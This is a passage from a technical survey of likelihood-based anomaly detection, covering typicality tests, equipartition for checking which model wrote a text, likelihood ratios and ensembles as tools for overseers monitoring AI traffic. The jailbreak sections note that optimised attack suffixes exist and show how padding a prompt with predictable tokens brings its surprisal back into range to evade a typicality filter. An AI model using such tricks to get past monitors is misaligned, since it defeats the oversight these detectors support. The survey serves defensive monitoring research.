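Single anomalous items are hard to detect because scores vary so much from item to item. For example, anomalous items might score one standard deviation lower on average than normal items, with both sets of scores bell-shaped and equally spread. A two-sided test with a 1% false-positive rate would then flag 6% of single anomalous items, 72% of batches of ten anomalous items and 99% of batches of 25. Batches are easier to detect because their average scores vary less than single scores.

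Ordinary texts vary a great deal in how predictable they are, though longer texts vary less. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets overlapped heavily in perplexity for both a summarisation model and a translation model. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) shows that, in a set of 925 Reddit stories, mean surprisal varied less among longer stories.

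Testing both sides also lowers recall on anomalies with high surprisal, because the permitted false alarms are split between two thresholds. If anomalous scores average three standard deviations above normal ones, a one-sided test at a 1% false-positive rate catches 75% of them and a two-sided test catches 66%.

Batch tests are better suited to detecting drift in traffic as a whole, but they need far more data if only part of the traffic has changed. In the example with a difference of one standard deviation, about 24 items are enough for 99% recall if all of them are anomalous. If only a tenth are, the average moves a tenth as far, and the test needs about 2,400.

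The bootstrapped margin also treats items as independent, which they are not in real traffic. People send more code on weekdays and more homework questions in term time, so hourly averages vary more than the averages of random batches. Resampling whole hours or days would give a more realistic margin.

Unreadable strings raise the average score and repetitive requests lower it, so a batch that contains both may also look normal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this because it compares the whole distribution of scores. Under the ImageNet model, it flagged 89% of batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, while the typicality test flagged 74%.

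### Structure in the residuals

Mean surprisal does not depend on the order of the individual surprisals, so if the biased coin gives 600 heads followed by 400 tails, the mean is still exactly 0.673 nats. The sequence passes the typicality test, although nobody would believe that the flips were independent.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, designed a test that uses this order. They read an image as a sequence of $d$ colour values and use a model to predict each value from those before it. The residual is the actual value minus the prediction, scaled to have a variance of 1. If the image comes from the reference source and the predictions are good, the residuals should be white noise, meaning that no residual helps to predict another by a linear rule. Leftover structure, such as the outline of a face that the model did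 not expect, makes residuals correlate with their neighbours. The Box–Pierce statistic adds up these correlations:

$$Q=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Here $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between residuals $l$ positions apart. For independent bell-shaped residuals, $Q$ is about $L$. For the 600 heads and 400 tails, neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.998, so with $L=1$, $Q$ is about 996 instead of about 1.

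The test needs only the average of each prediction, not the full distribution, which makes it less sensitive to modelling errors. For images, Wang and colleagues kept only the correlations between vertically aligned pixels, because the others mostly added noise. The table gives AUROCs for tests on single images with models that predict one pixel at a time.

| Reference data | Anomalous data | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Residual test |
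|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The two-sided test corrects the worst failures but does worse on faces, which the one-sided test already ranked correctly. In the last row, the two collections have similar textures and differ mainly in content, and all three tests perform close to chance. The residual test reached 0.84 there when the group used a different kind of model, a variational autoencoder, to reconstruct each image and applied the test to what remained. On a further set of synthetic images with smaller differences in content, the residual test had no consistent advantage.

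The residual test separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95, even with a simple linear model. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests do well on the usual image benchmarks mostly by being sensitive to low-level texture. They also suspect that unsupervised tests may have to be built for particular problems, using knowledge of the likely anomalies.

Tokens have no numerical value from which to subtract a prediction. The closest equivalent for text is surprisal minus entropy, $s_t-H_t$, which the LessWrong post proposed using to identify the tokens in attack suffixes.

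### Equipartition for language models

The coin's typical set exists because the average of many independent flips settles down. Language models choose each token in the light of all the previous ones, so the coin's theorem doesn't cover them. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that does. If a model samples a text from its own probabilities, then for any margin $\varepsilon>0$

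$$\lim_{N\to\infty}P\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(s_t-H_t)\right|>\varepsilon\right)=0$$

The first part of the sum is the text's mean surprisal, and the second is the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. Under the theorem, poems can therefore have higher perplexity than recipes, because their entropy will be higher too.

The reason is that $H_t$ is by definition the expected value of $s_t$ once the earlier tokens are known. Each difference $s_t-H_t$ therefore averages zero whatever came before, and differences at separate positions are uncorrelated. Their variances simply add up, so the variance of the mean is

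$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[(s_t-H_t)^2\big]$$

If a typical difference is 1.5 nats, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.15 nats after 100 tokens and 0.05 after 1,000.

Mudireddy and colleagues found that mean surprisal consistently stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy in texts that GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B generated by sampling from the 100 most probable tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports that the two measures also converged in outputs from Llama 3 8B Instruct on several tasks.

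The mean surprisal of texts from other sources did not converge to the entropy. Under Llama 3.1 8B, it was several standard deviations above the entropy for a magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, and several below for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Llama had evidently memorised the *Alice* passage, since the average entropy was only 0.08 nats per token. Text sampled from the model's own probabilities would sometimes include a less likely word, but the passage contains none, so its surprisal falls below the entropy. An unusually low score can therefore indicate memorised text.

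### Checking whether a model wrote a text

An overseer can use equipartition to check whether a particular model produced a given output. The check could expose an altered log, a response that someone else partly wrote, or a provider that has swapped one model for another.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, accept a text as a model's own if its mean surprisal differs from the average entropy by at most $t$. They prove a limit on how often the test wrongly rejects the model's own text. For small $t$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

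$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n-H_n)\right|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{N\,t^2}{2c^2(\ln V)^2}\right),\qquad c\approx 8.16$$

The bound on the error falls exponentially with text length, but it starts very high. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a margin of 0.5 nats, the text must be about 300,000 tokens long to guarantee an error below 1%.

The test performs much better in practice. Radvand and colleagues had three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, continue the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. They chose thresholds at which the test attributed at most 1% of the human originals to the model. The test then identified at least 90% of the model's continuations in eight of the nine combinations of model and text type, and 72% in the ninth. On Wikipedia paragraphs, mean surprisal alone identified only 1% to 5% of the continuations,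 so most of the improvement came from subtracting the entropy. Between 30 and 150 tokens were usually enough for near-best results.

At these rates, a monitor that flags text the model did not write would catch 99% of human text but also falsely flag up to 28% of the model's own. The experiments used only the upper threshold, because the 30 human-written tokens at the start shifted every score. The results therefore don't show how well a lower threshold works.

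*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a related study of detectors for machine-written text, found that a plain perplexity threshold wrongly flagged too much formal human writing. Comparing perplexity with its expected level removed that error but made the detector generalise less well to text from other models.

### How sampling, prompts and length weaken the check

The theorem holds for the probabilities that the system samples from, which often differ from the model's original ones. Operators commonly lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or truncate the distribution to the most probable tokens. In the earlier example, the words "nine", "ten", "two" and "noon" had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy was 1.28 nats. If the system samples at a temperature of 0.5, the expected surprisal under the original probabilities falls to 1.14. Sampling from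 only the top two words lowers it to 1.04, and always choosing "nine" lowers it to 0.92. The gap between the expected surprisal and the original entropy doesn't shrink as the text grows, so a false alarm becomes more certain with longer outputs.

The remedy is to compute both surprisal and entropy from the adjusted probabilities. Any token that truncation excluded then has zero probability, so the sampler cannot have chosen it. The monitor must know the sampler's settings to do this.

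Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured how much sampling settings affect perplexity. They had Llama 3.2 3B generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the generated texts had a perplexity of 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 38 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1. A mild penalty on repeated words raised perplexity to 108.

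Detectors that correct for expected surprisal were also affected. Binoculars, which divides a text's surprisal by an expected value computed from two related models, separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.1, the AUROC was 0.02 because the scores still separated the two groups, but in the opposite order. With the mild repetition penalty, the AUROC was 0.07, and Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold for high scores would fix that failure. A second threshold would not help Fast-DetectGPT, a similar detector, because its scores for human and machine texts overlapped completely under the same penalty.

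Every probability depends on the prompt, so a monitor that receives an answer without the system prompt will compute different surprisals and entropies from those at the time of sampling. A fixed expected value cannot replace entropies computed with the full prompt. Yang and colleagues found that training Llama models to be helpful and safe reduced the effective number of choices per token (the exponential of the average entropy) by a factor of two to five. This number also varied with the prompt and usually fell as the answer went on. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) describes long outputs of equal length as having similar likelihoods, but this applies to answers to the same prompt, not to mixed traffic.

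In short outputs, a single token can decide the result of a typicality test. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens and at each position assigns probability 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to another. The entropy is 0.056 nats per token. In 82% of outputs, every token is the likely one, and the mean surprisal is 0.010. If the model samples the unlikely token once, the mean rises to 0.24, more than four times the entropy, even though the sampling was normal.

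If the overseer can't obtain the model's probabilities, the scores have to come from another model, and the theorem no longer applies. Radvand and colleagues tried this with a model of about a billion parameters on a large collection of human and machine texts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected 82.5% of the unedited machine texts, but only 48.6% after words were replaced with synonyms.

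### Anomalies with ordinary surprisal

A two-sided test can't flag an anomaly whose mean surprisal is ordinary. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA faces and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs' mean surprisal was closer to the expected value than that of unseen faces, so any margin that rejected the photographs would also have rejected the faces. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch contained 150 images.

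An attacker can also pad a prompt to bring its mean surprisal into the accepted range. For example, if ordinary prompts average 2.2 nats per token, a prompt with 100 ordinary tokens and an optimised suffix of 20 tokens at 8 nats each has a mean surprisal of 3.2 nats. Adding 55 very predictable tokens at 0.1 nats each brings the mean back to 2.2. Windowed perplexity would still detect the suffix, so a typicality test is better as a supplement to it than as a replacement.

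Fluent jailbreaks don't need padding to have normal surprisal. In the conversations that Creo and colleagues analysed, toxic jailbreak attempts and normal messages had similar surprisal, so adding a minimum surprisal threshold would help only if the attempts clustered at both extremes.

The clearest recent uses of two-sided tests on language models try to determine who wrote a text. Security monitors may still use one-sided tests. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), for instance, describes a model that scores each computer log entry given the earlier ones and flags it as an attack only if its perplexity is high, so it could miss an attack that repeats one routine command. *Trust The Typical* applies typicality testing to vectors that represent whole texts, not to token probabilities.

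Equipartition is also of limited use for detecting whether a model's own output is harmful. The theorem covers anything the model samples in the normal way, whatever its quality or intent. Some of the very long texts that Mudireddy and colleagues generated were repetitive and ungrammatical, but their mean surprisal still matched their entropy. A lie or a harmful answer to a jailbreak will also match if the same model writes and scores it.

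## Likelihood ratios and ensembles

The tests described so far score a text with a single model. If that model gives a text a mean surprisal of 3.6 nats, the text may be unlike the reference data, or it may be hard for any model to predict. A second model can help distinguish these cases.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general language model (the base model) by training it further on the company's own contracts. The base and fine-tuned models then both score two new documents. The figures are invented.

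| Document | Surprisal, fine-tuned model | Surprisal, base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 3.0 | +0.6 |
| Second | 3.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |

Under the fine-tuned model the perplexities are 37 and 30, so a perplexity threshold would barely separate the documents. But training on contracts made the first document harder to predict and the second one easier. The second is probably a contract full of rare names and figures, and the first is probably not a contract at all. The difference in the last column is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, divided by the number of tokens:

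$$\bar{s}_{\text{fine}}-\bar{s}_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P_{\text{base}}(x)}{P_{\text{fine}}(x)}$$

With a threshold of zero, only the first document counts as out-of-distribution.

### What the second model cancels

Mean surprisal is the entropy of the source plus its divergence from the model. The entropy belongs to the source, so it is the same whichever model does the scoring, and subtraction removes it. For data from a source $q$, a main model $p_1$ and a second model $p_2$,

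$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_2)$$

The three invented sources from the discussion of entropy show the effect. Perplexity ranked the simple, anomalous text as the most normal. Suppose a second model, trained on more general data, diverges from the three sources by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 nats per token, respectively.

| Source | Surprisal, main model | Surprisal, second model | Difference |
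|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Simple, anomalous text | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Varied, harmless text | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 |

The anomalous text now has the highest score. For continuous data, a ratio also avoids the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh described. Changing coordinates divides both densities at a point by the same stretching factor, so their ratio stays the same.

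### The best test between two known sources

The main theoretical argument for likelihood ratios is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It applies when the probabilities of an item $x$ under harmless traffic, $g(x)$, and under anomalous traffic, $h(x)$, are both known. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, none has higher recall than the one that flags the items with the largest $h(x)/g(x)$.

Flagging an item $x$ adds $g(x)$ to the false-positive rate and $h(x)$ to recall, so a monitor with a fixed false-positive rate catches the most harmful traffic by flagging the items with the highest $h(x)/g(x)$. Suppose that song lyrics and requests to ignore the system's instructions each make up 1% of harmless traffic, but that lyrics make up 0.5% of harmful traffic and the requests make up 20%. Flagging either category gives a false-positive rate of 1%, but flagging the requests catches 40 times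 as much harmful traffic. A score based on $g$ alone gives no reason to prefer either category.

In practice the overseer rarely knows $h$ and has to use a guess instead. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare earlier detectors by treating each as a different guess about the anomalous source, an idea they credit to a 2022 paper by Zhang and Wischik. Even thresholding plain likelihood fits this scheme, because it is equivalent to thresholding a ratio against a source that produces every text with equal probability. That guess suits optimised suffixes, which look much like random tokens, and Hu and colleagues built it into their method for labelling attack tokens. It is a poor guess for anomalies written in ordinary language.

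When a second model stands in for the unknown distribution of anomalies, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that the likelihood ratio is the best test only against that stand-in. The equation for the average score shows that the ratio tends to flag a source that diverges less from the second model than from the main one. If an anomalous source is equally far from both, its average score is near zero, however strange it is.

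### Corrupted data as the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never encountered. Their reference data were sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the anomalies came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Each sequence had 250 letters, and a model predicted the letters one at a time, as a language model predicts tokens.

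Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.626. The group found that it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown bacterium can easily have a familiar one. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each item as a mixture of background, which many sources share, and semantic content, which is specific to the reference data. In text, the background might be common function words. If $B$ and $S$ are the positions of the two parts, the log ratio of the main model $p$ to a background model $p_0$ is

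$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=\sum_{t\in B}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})}+\sum_{t\in S}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

When both models predict the background equally well, the background terms sum to about zero and only the semantic part affects the ratio. Nobody has to label which positions are background and which are semantic. Here a low ratio indicates an anomaly, because the main model's likelihood is in the numerator.

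To get a background model, the group trained a second copy of the network on reference data in which they had replaced letters at random, at a rate of 10% to 20% in most experiments. This destroys the longer patterns but leaves the overall composition roughly intact. The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria to 0.755. At a threshold that catches 80% of the new bacteria, the share of known bacteria flagged by mistake fell from 66% to 47%, which is still high. The AUROC gains on images were much larger, from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for SVHN house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs.

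The right amount of damage is hard to know in advance. Ren and colleagues chose it using other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they also show that simulated anomalies can work. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, makes the related objection that someone must first work out what the background of the data is and then model it. For text, the choice of background isn't obvious. In 2020, Gangal and colleagues trained their background model on random combinations of words, which removes grammar along with meaning.

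### A compressor as the second model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoided training a second model by using file compression. A compressor gives short codes to simple inputs and long codes to complex ones. If it stores $x$ in $L(x)$ bits, one can treat it as a model with probability $2^{-L(x)}$. The score is then

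$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

and a high value marks an anomaly. For models trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood and compressed size had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger across a dozen image collections. The likelihood was mostly a measure of simplicity. Correcting for it raised the AUROC of a Glow model on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

Some of that success came from the test set-up. Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with the model's training images, which a model predicts slightly better than new ones. By this measure, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs also looked anomalous, with an AUROC of 0.618 when it should have been 0.5. The 0.736 they report for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, is therefore less impressive than it appears. The choice of compressor also matters. With the common PNG format, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.787.

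Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the test with PNG and a newer type of flow model. They got a similar AUROC of 0.782 with CIFAR-10 as the reference data. With CelebA faces as the reference data, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 0.179 to 0.077 on house numbers.

For text, a compressor might help most with detecting repetition. In an invented example, ordinary text takes 2.2 nats per token under a language model and 6.5 under a general-purpose compressor, a difference of −4.3. For ten copies of one ordinary passage, the model uses 2.2 nats per token on the first copy and 0.5 on the others, an average of 0.67. The compressor uses 6.5 on the first copy and almost nothing on the rest, an average of 0.65. The difference rises from −4.3 to about zero, while the perplexity falls from 9 to 2. Serrà and colleagues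 describe the same mechanism for simple images.

### A model of more general data

Other groups keep the second model but train it on broader data. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. They argue that all natural images share low-level features, such as smooth patches of colour, and that these dominate the likelihood. Both models learn these features, so the ratio removes them. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 on house numbers, but only from 0.517 to 0.668 on CIFAR-100.

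Using different architectures for the two models can make detection worse than chance. When Schirrmeister and colleagues kept the Glow model for CIFAR-10 but used a PixelCNN++ model for the general images, the AUROC on house numbers dropped to 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. This difference between the architectures outweighed the difference between the training sets, so ordinary photographs scored as more anomalous than house numbers. The opposite pairing, with PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and Glow for the general images, reached 0.948. On average across all the datasets, though, matching architectures worked best.

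### A language model before and after fine-tuning

A base language model and its fine-tuned version match automatically because they have the same architecture and vocabulary. The base model has learned from a broad sample of human writing, and many organisations already have both models. Zhang and colleagues compare them much as in the contract example, but use the probabilities of whole texts instead of averages per token.

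The tests used Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Most used versions fine-tuned on the reference data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 are collections of requests to digital assistants. The last four rows come from spam filtering, where the model was fine-tuned only on legitimate messages.

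| Reference data | Anomalous data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS, five kinds of request | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
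| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| LingSpam, legitimate messages | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Enron, legitimate emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin, legitimate emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS, legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first two rows exaggerate the improvement. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE, and Zhang and colleagues use the likelihood of the whole text, which shrinks with every token. They recognise that this explains the very low AUROCs. Perplexity uses the average log-probability per token and would avoid most of the problem.

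Differences in length may also make the ratio look better than it is, because its formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens either. If fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.5 nats per token on a 400-token post, the log ratio is −200. A 20-token review with the same reduction per token scores only −10 and looks far more anomalous. The comparison with long film reviews is fairer, and the ratio still improved the AUROC there from 0.755 to 1.000.

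The results on assistant requests are more informative, because normal and anomalous requests are similar in style and differ in what they ask for. Arora and colleagues had found that perplexity from the smallest GPT-2 detects this kind of shift poorly. On SNIPS, a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous requests also flags 39% of normal ones when the score is likelihood, but only 3% when it is the likelihood ratio. CLINC150 is harder, and even the ratio flags 38% of normal requests at the same recall. A method that also used the labels of the dataset's 150 request types did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982.

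Jin and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried this ratio with GPT-2 and found it worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models trained on more text. Further increases in size don't seem to help much, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.915 on CLINC150, about the same as the smaller Llama.

### Anomalies that the base model predicts no better

In the table, the likelihood ratio fails most clearly on text-message spam. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Zhang and colleagues explain that a base model represents ordinary human language, which doesn't include deliberate misspellings. Both models predict them badly, so the ratio cancels the signal that made the messages stand out. The long technical headers in SpamAssassin emails cause a similar problem. The two methods' AUROCs on SpamAssassin are almost equal, but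 at 95% recall the ratio flags 30% of legitimate emails, while likelihood alone flags only 10%.

An optimised suffix should cause the same problem. Suppose a 20-token request averages 2 nats of surprisal per token and is followed by a 20-token suffix that averages 12. The perplexity of the whole input is about 1,100, which any perplexity filter would catch. If fine-tuning lowered the request's surprisal by 0.5 nats per token and left the suffix's unchanged, the ratio score would be −0.25. A harmless request on a slightly unfamiliar subject could easily score the same, so a monitor that uses ratios would still need a perplexity filter.

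Fluent jailbreaks are a more promising target for likelihood ratios. Web text includes plenty of role-play and fiction, and perhaps some published jailbreaks, so a base model trained on it may predict such a prompt better than a model fine-tuned on, say, questions about bank accounts. The ratio between the two models' likelihoods would then flag the prompt even if its perplexity is ordinary, but it would also flag a harmless short story for the same reason.

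Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the second model on spam, so that it estimated $h$ itself instead of serving as a stand-in. This is close to the situation that the Neyman–Pearson lemma describes, but it requires collecting examples of spam first. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC on text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000, and on the other three spam collections it was at least 0.998.

### Scoring the answer instead of the question

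The ratio works poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could spot questions from outside a model's field, using three chat models that other groups had specialised from Llama 2, including MetaMath for mathematics and law-chat for law. With legal cases as the reference data, the ratio computed on the question gave an AUROC of 0.246 for general reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0. A value this far below 0.5 means that the ratio usually ranked legal and general questions in the wrong order.

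They therefore had the specialised model answer first and then scored its answer, which is often odd when the question is outside the model's field. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. Computing the ratio on the answer alone raised the AUROC from 0.246 to 0.908 for law-chat, and from 0.214 to 0.638 for MetaMath with competition mathematics as the reference data.

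A monitor can also score the answer in the context of the question. This worked even better for MetaMath, with an AUROC of 0.739, but gave 0.392 for law-chat. On questions about everyday physical tasks, law-chat's AUROC was 0.0045, meaning the score ranked the two classes almost entirely in reverse. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone because its AUROC stays above 0.5, although one of their additional results, for the 13-billion-parameter MetaMath, is 0.496. An overseer would have to test which version suits a given model.

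### Parts of a record that only one model has learned

A workplace monitor from November 2026 shows what a likelihood ratio would and wouldn't cancel. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a detector for insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. The detector is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on simulated activity logs of harmless workers, and it scores each working day by the mean surprisal of that day's record. The test data held 42,468 days from 149 workers, including 1,362 days on which a scripted insider was active.

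Each record begins with a profile of the worker, such as department and personality scores, followed by what the worker did. When the detector's score was averaged over all tokens, its AUROC was 0.663. When Angdembay left the profile tokens out of the average, without changing the input or the predictions, the AUROC rose to 0.843. The profile is similar to the background in Ren and colleagues' work, and here a person could mark it and exclude it from the average.

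A likelihood ratio against the base model might have cancelled some of the noise from the profile fields, but not all of the profile's influence. In a second experiment, Angdembay replaced each insider's profile with another worker's and kept the activities the same. The activities' surprisal rose by 0.154 nats per token under the fine-tuned model and hardly changed under the base model, because fine-tuning had taught the model which activities go with which kind of worker. Subtracting the base model's surprisal would leave that effect in the score, so a worker with an unusual profile for the job could still look suspicious.

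### Ensembles and the WAIC score

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same reference data, each from different random starting weights. Training should push the models towards the same predictions on items similar to that data. On other items, their predictions may depend more on random differences in training, so disagreement would suggest that an item is unfamiliar.

Choi and colleagues turned this into an anomaly score in 2018, using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC. It is the mean log-likelihood across the models minus the variance:

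$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_k\big[\ln p_k(x)\big]-\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\ln p_k(x)\big]$$

Here $k$ runs over the models, and a low WAIC indicates an anomaly. Suppose five models give a normal text log-likelihoods of −219, −220, −220, −220 and −221. The mean is −220, the variance is 0.4 and the WAIC is −220.4. They give an anomalous text −170, −175, −180, −185 and −190. Its mean of −180 is higher, so plain likelihood would rank it as more normal. But its variance is 50, which lowers its WAIC to −230, so WAIC correctly ranks it as less normal.

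The example depends on whole-text log-likelihoods. If both texts have 100 tokens and the programmer first divides their log-likelihoods by 100, the means become −2.2 and −1.8, but the variances shrink by a factor of 10,000. The penalty on the anomalous text is then only 0.005, too small to correct the order. But whole-text variances may grow with length, so a long normal text could get a large penalty.

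In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi and colleagues used WAIC with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, which raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 on house numbers and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA faces. The success puzzled them because in a toy experiment with Gaussian distributions, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like likelihood, so it shouldn't detect items that lie too close to the peak. They guessed that house numbers are so unlike photographs that their likelihood depends strongly on how each model happened to be trained. On credit-card fraud, WAIC barely improved on a single model, scoring 0.947 against 0.946.

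### Attempts to repeat the result

For their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce the house-number result, also with five Glow models. Their WAIC scores for house numbers overlapped with those for photographs or were higher, so the test couldn't pick out the anomalies. They checked whether differences in the optimisation method or in when training stopped explained the discrepancy, and neither did. Two other groups that used ensembles of five measured how much WAIC adds to plain likelihood.

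| Study | Reference data | Anomalous data | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Choi and colleagues | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Ren and colleagues | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| Ren and colleagues | Known bacteria | New bacteria | 0.626 | 0.628 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
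| Bomatter and colleagues | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |

In the later studies, WAIC improved some very bad scores without making them usable, and it made some good ones worse. WAIC relies on the models in an ensemble disagreeing more about anomalous images than about normal ones. Bomatter and colleagues investigated why it failed in their CIFAR-10 models and found that the variance across the ensemble was much the same for both kinds of image.

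Li and colleagues defend WAIC by arguing that it should improve on a single model if the ensemble is large enough. With many models, the mean log-likelihood approaches that of a representative member, so the improvement is the average variance on anomalous data minus the average variance on normal data. This difference is positive only if the models disagree more about anomalies, which is the assumption that failed for Bomatter and colleagues. Adding models would make the variance estimate more precise but wouldn't increase the variance itself.

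### Errors that all the members share

One can write the log-likelihood from model $k$ as the true value plus an error $b(x)$ that all the models make and an error $e_k(x)$ of its own:

$$\ln p_k(x)=\ln p^*(x)+b(x)+e_k(x)$$

The variance across models depends only on $e_k$. If all the members overrate an item by the same amount, WAIC counts their agreement as evidence that the item is normal. Agreement is just as unhelpful if the true likelihood of an anomaly is high, which the entropy argument allows.

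Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow models on four different image collections, including CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and compared how the models ranked images by likelihood. The rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models. If models with different training data agree this closely, models that differ only in their random starting weights are unlikely to disagree much.

Language models share errors as well. Xu and Yan and their colleagues found that repetition raised token probabilities in every family of models they examined, so all members of an ensemble drawn from those families would assign a loop a very high probability. Copies fine-tuned from one base model have even more in common. Members from different families should be more independent, but they may also score normal text differently because some are better than others, as Schirrmeister and colleagues found with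 one of their mixed pairs. Combining different kinds of evidence is another way to get independent errors, as when Feng and colleagues pair a guard model with a perplexity score.

### The cost of extra models

A perplexity filter can reuse the main model's probabilities, but a likelihood ratio needs at least one more pass through a model of similar size for every item. With LoRA, the same stored model can act as either the fine-tuned or the base model, depending on whether the added weights are switched on. This saves memory but not time. Angdembay computed both surprisals this way.

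An ensemble of five models needs five training runs and five passes per item, and the returns diminish quickly. Ren and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several classifiers on the bacteria. A single classifier had an AUROC of 0.634, an ensemble of five had 0.682 and an ensemble of twenty had 0.695. The likelihood ratio reached 0.755 with two models.

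## Distances and densities in a model's internal representations

The scores described so far all use token probabilities. A model turns the text into vectors to compute those probabilities, and a monitor can also measure how far a text's vector lies from the vectors of reference texts. Two prompts that make the same request in different words may differ greatly in surprisal but tend to have similar vectors, so a vector-based score might depend more on content and less on wording.

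### From a text to a vector

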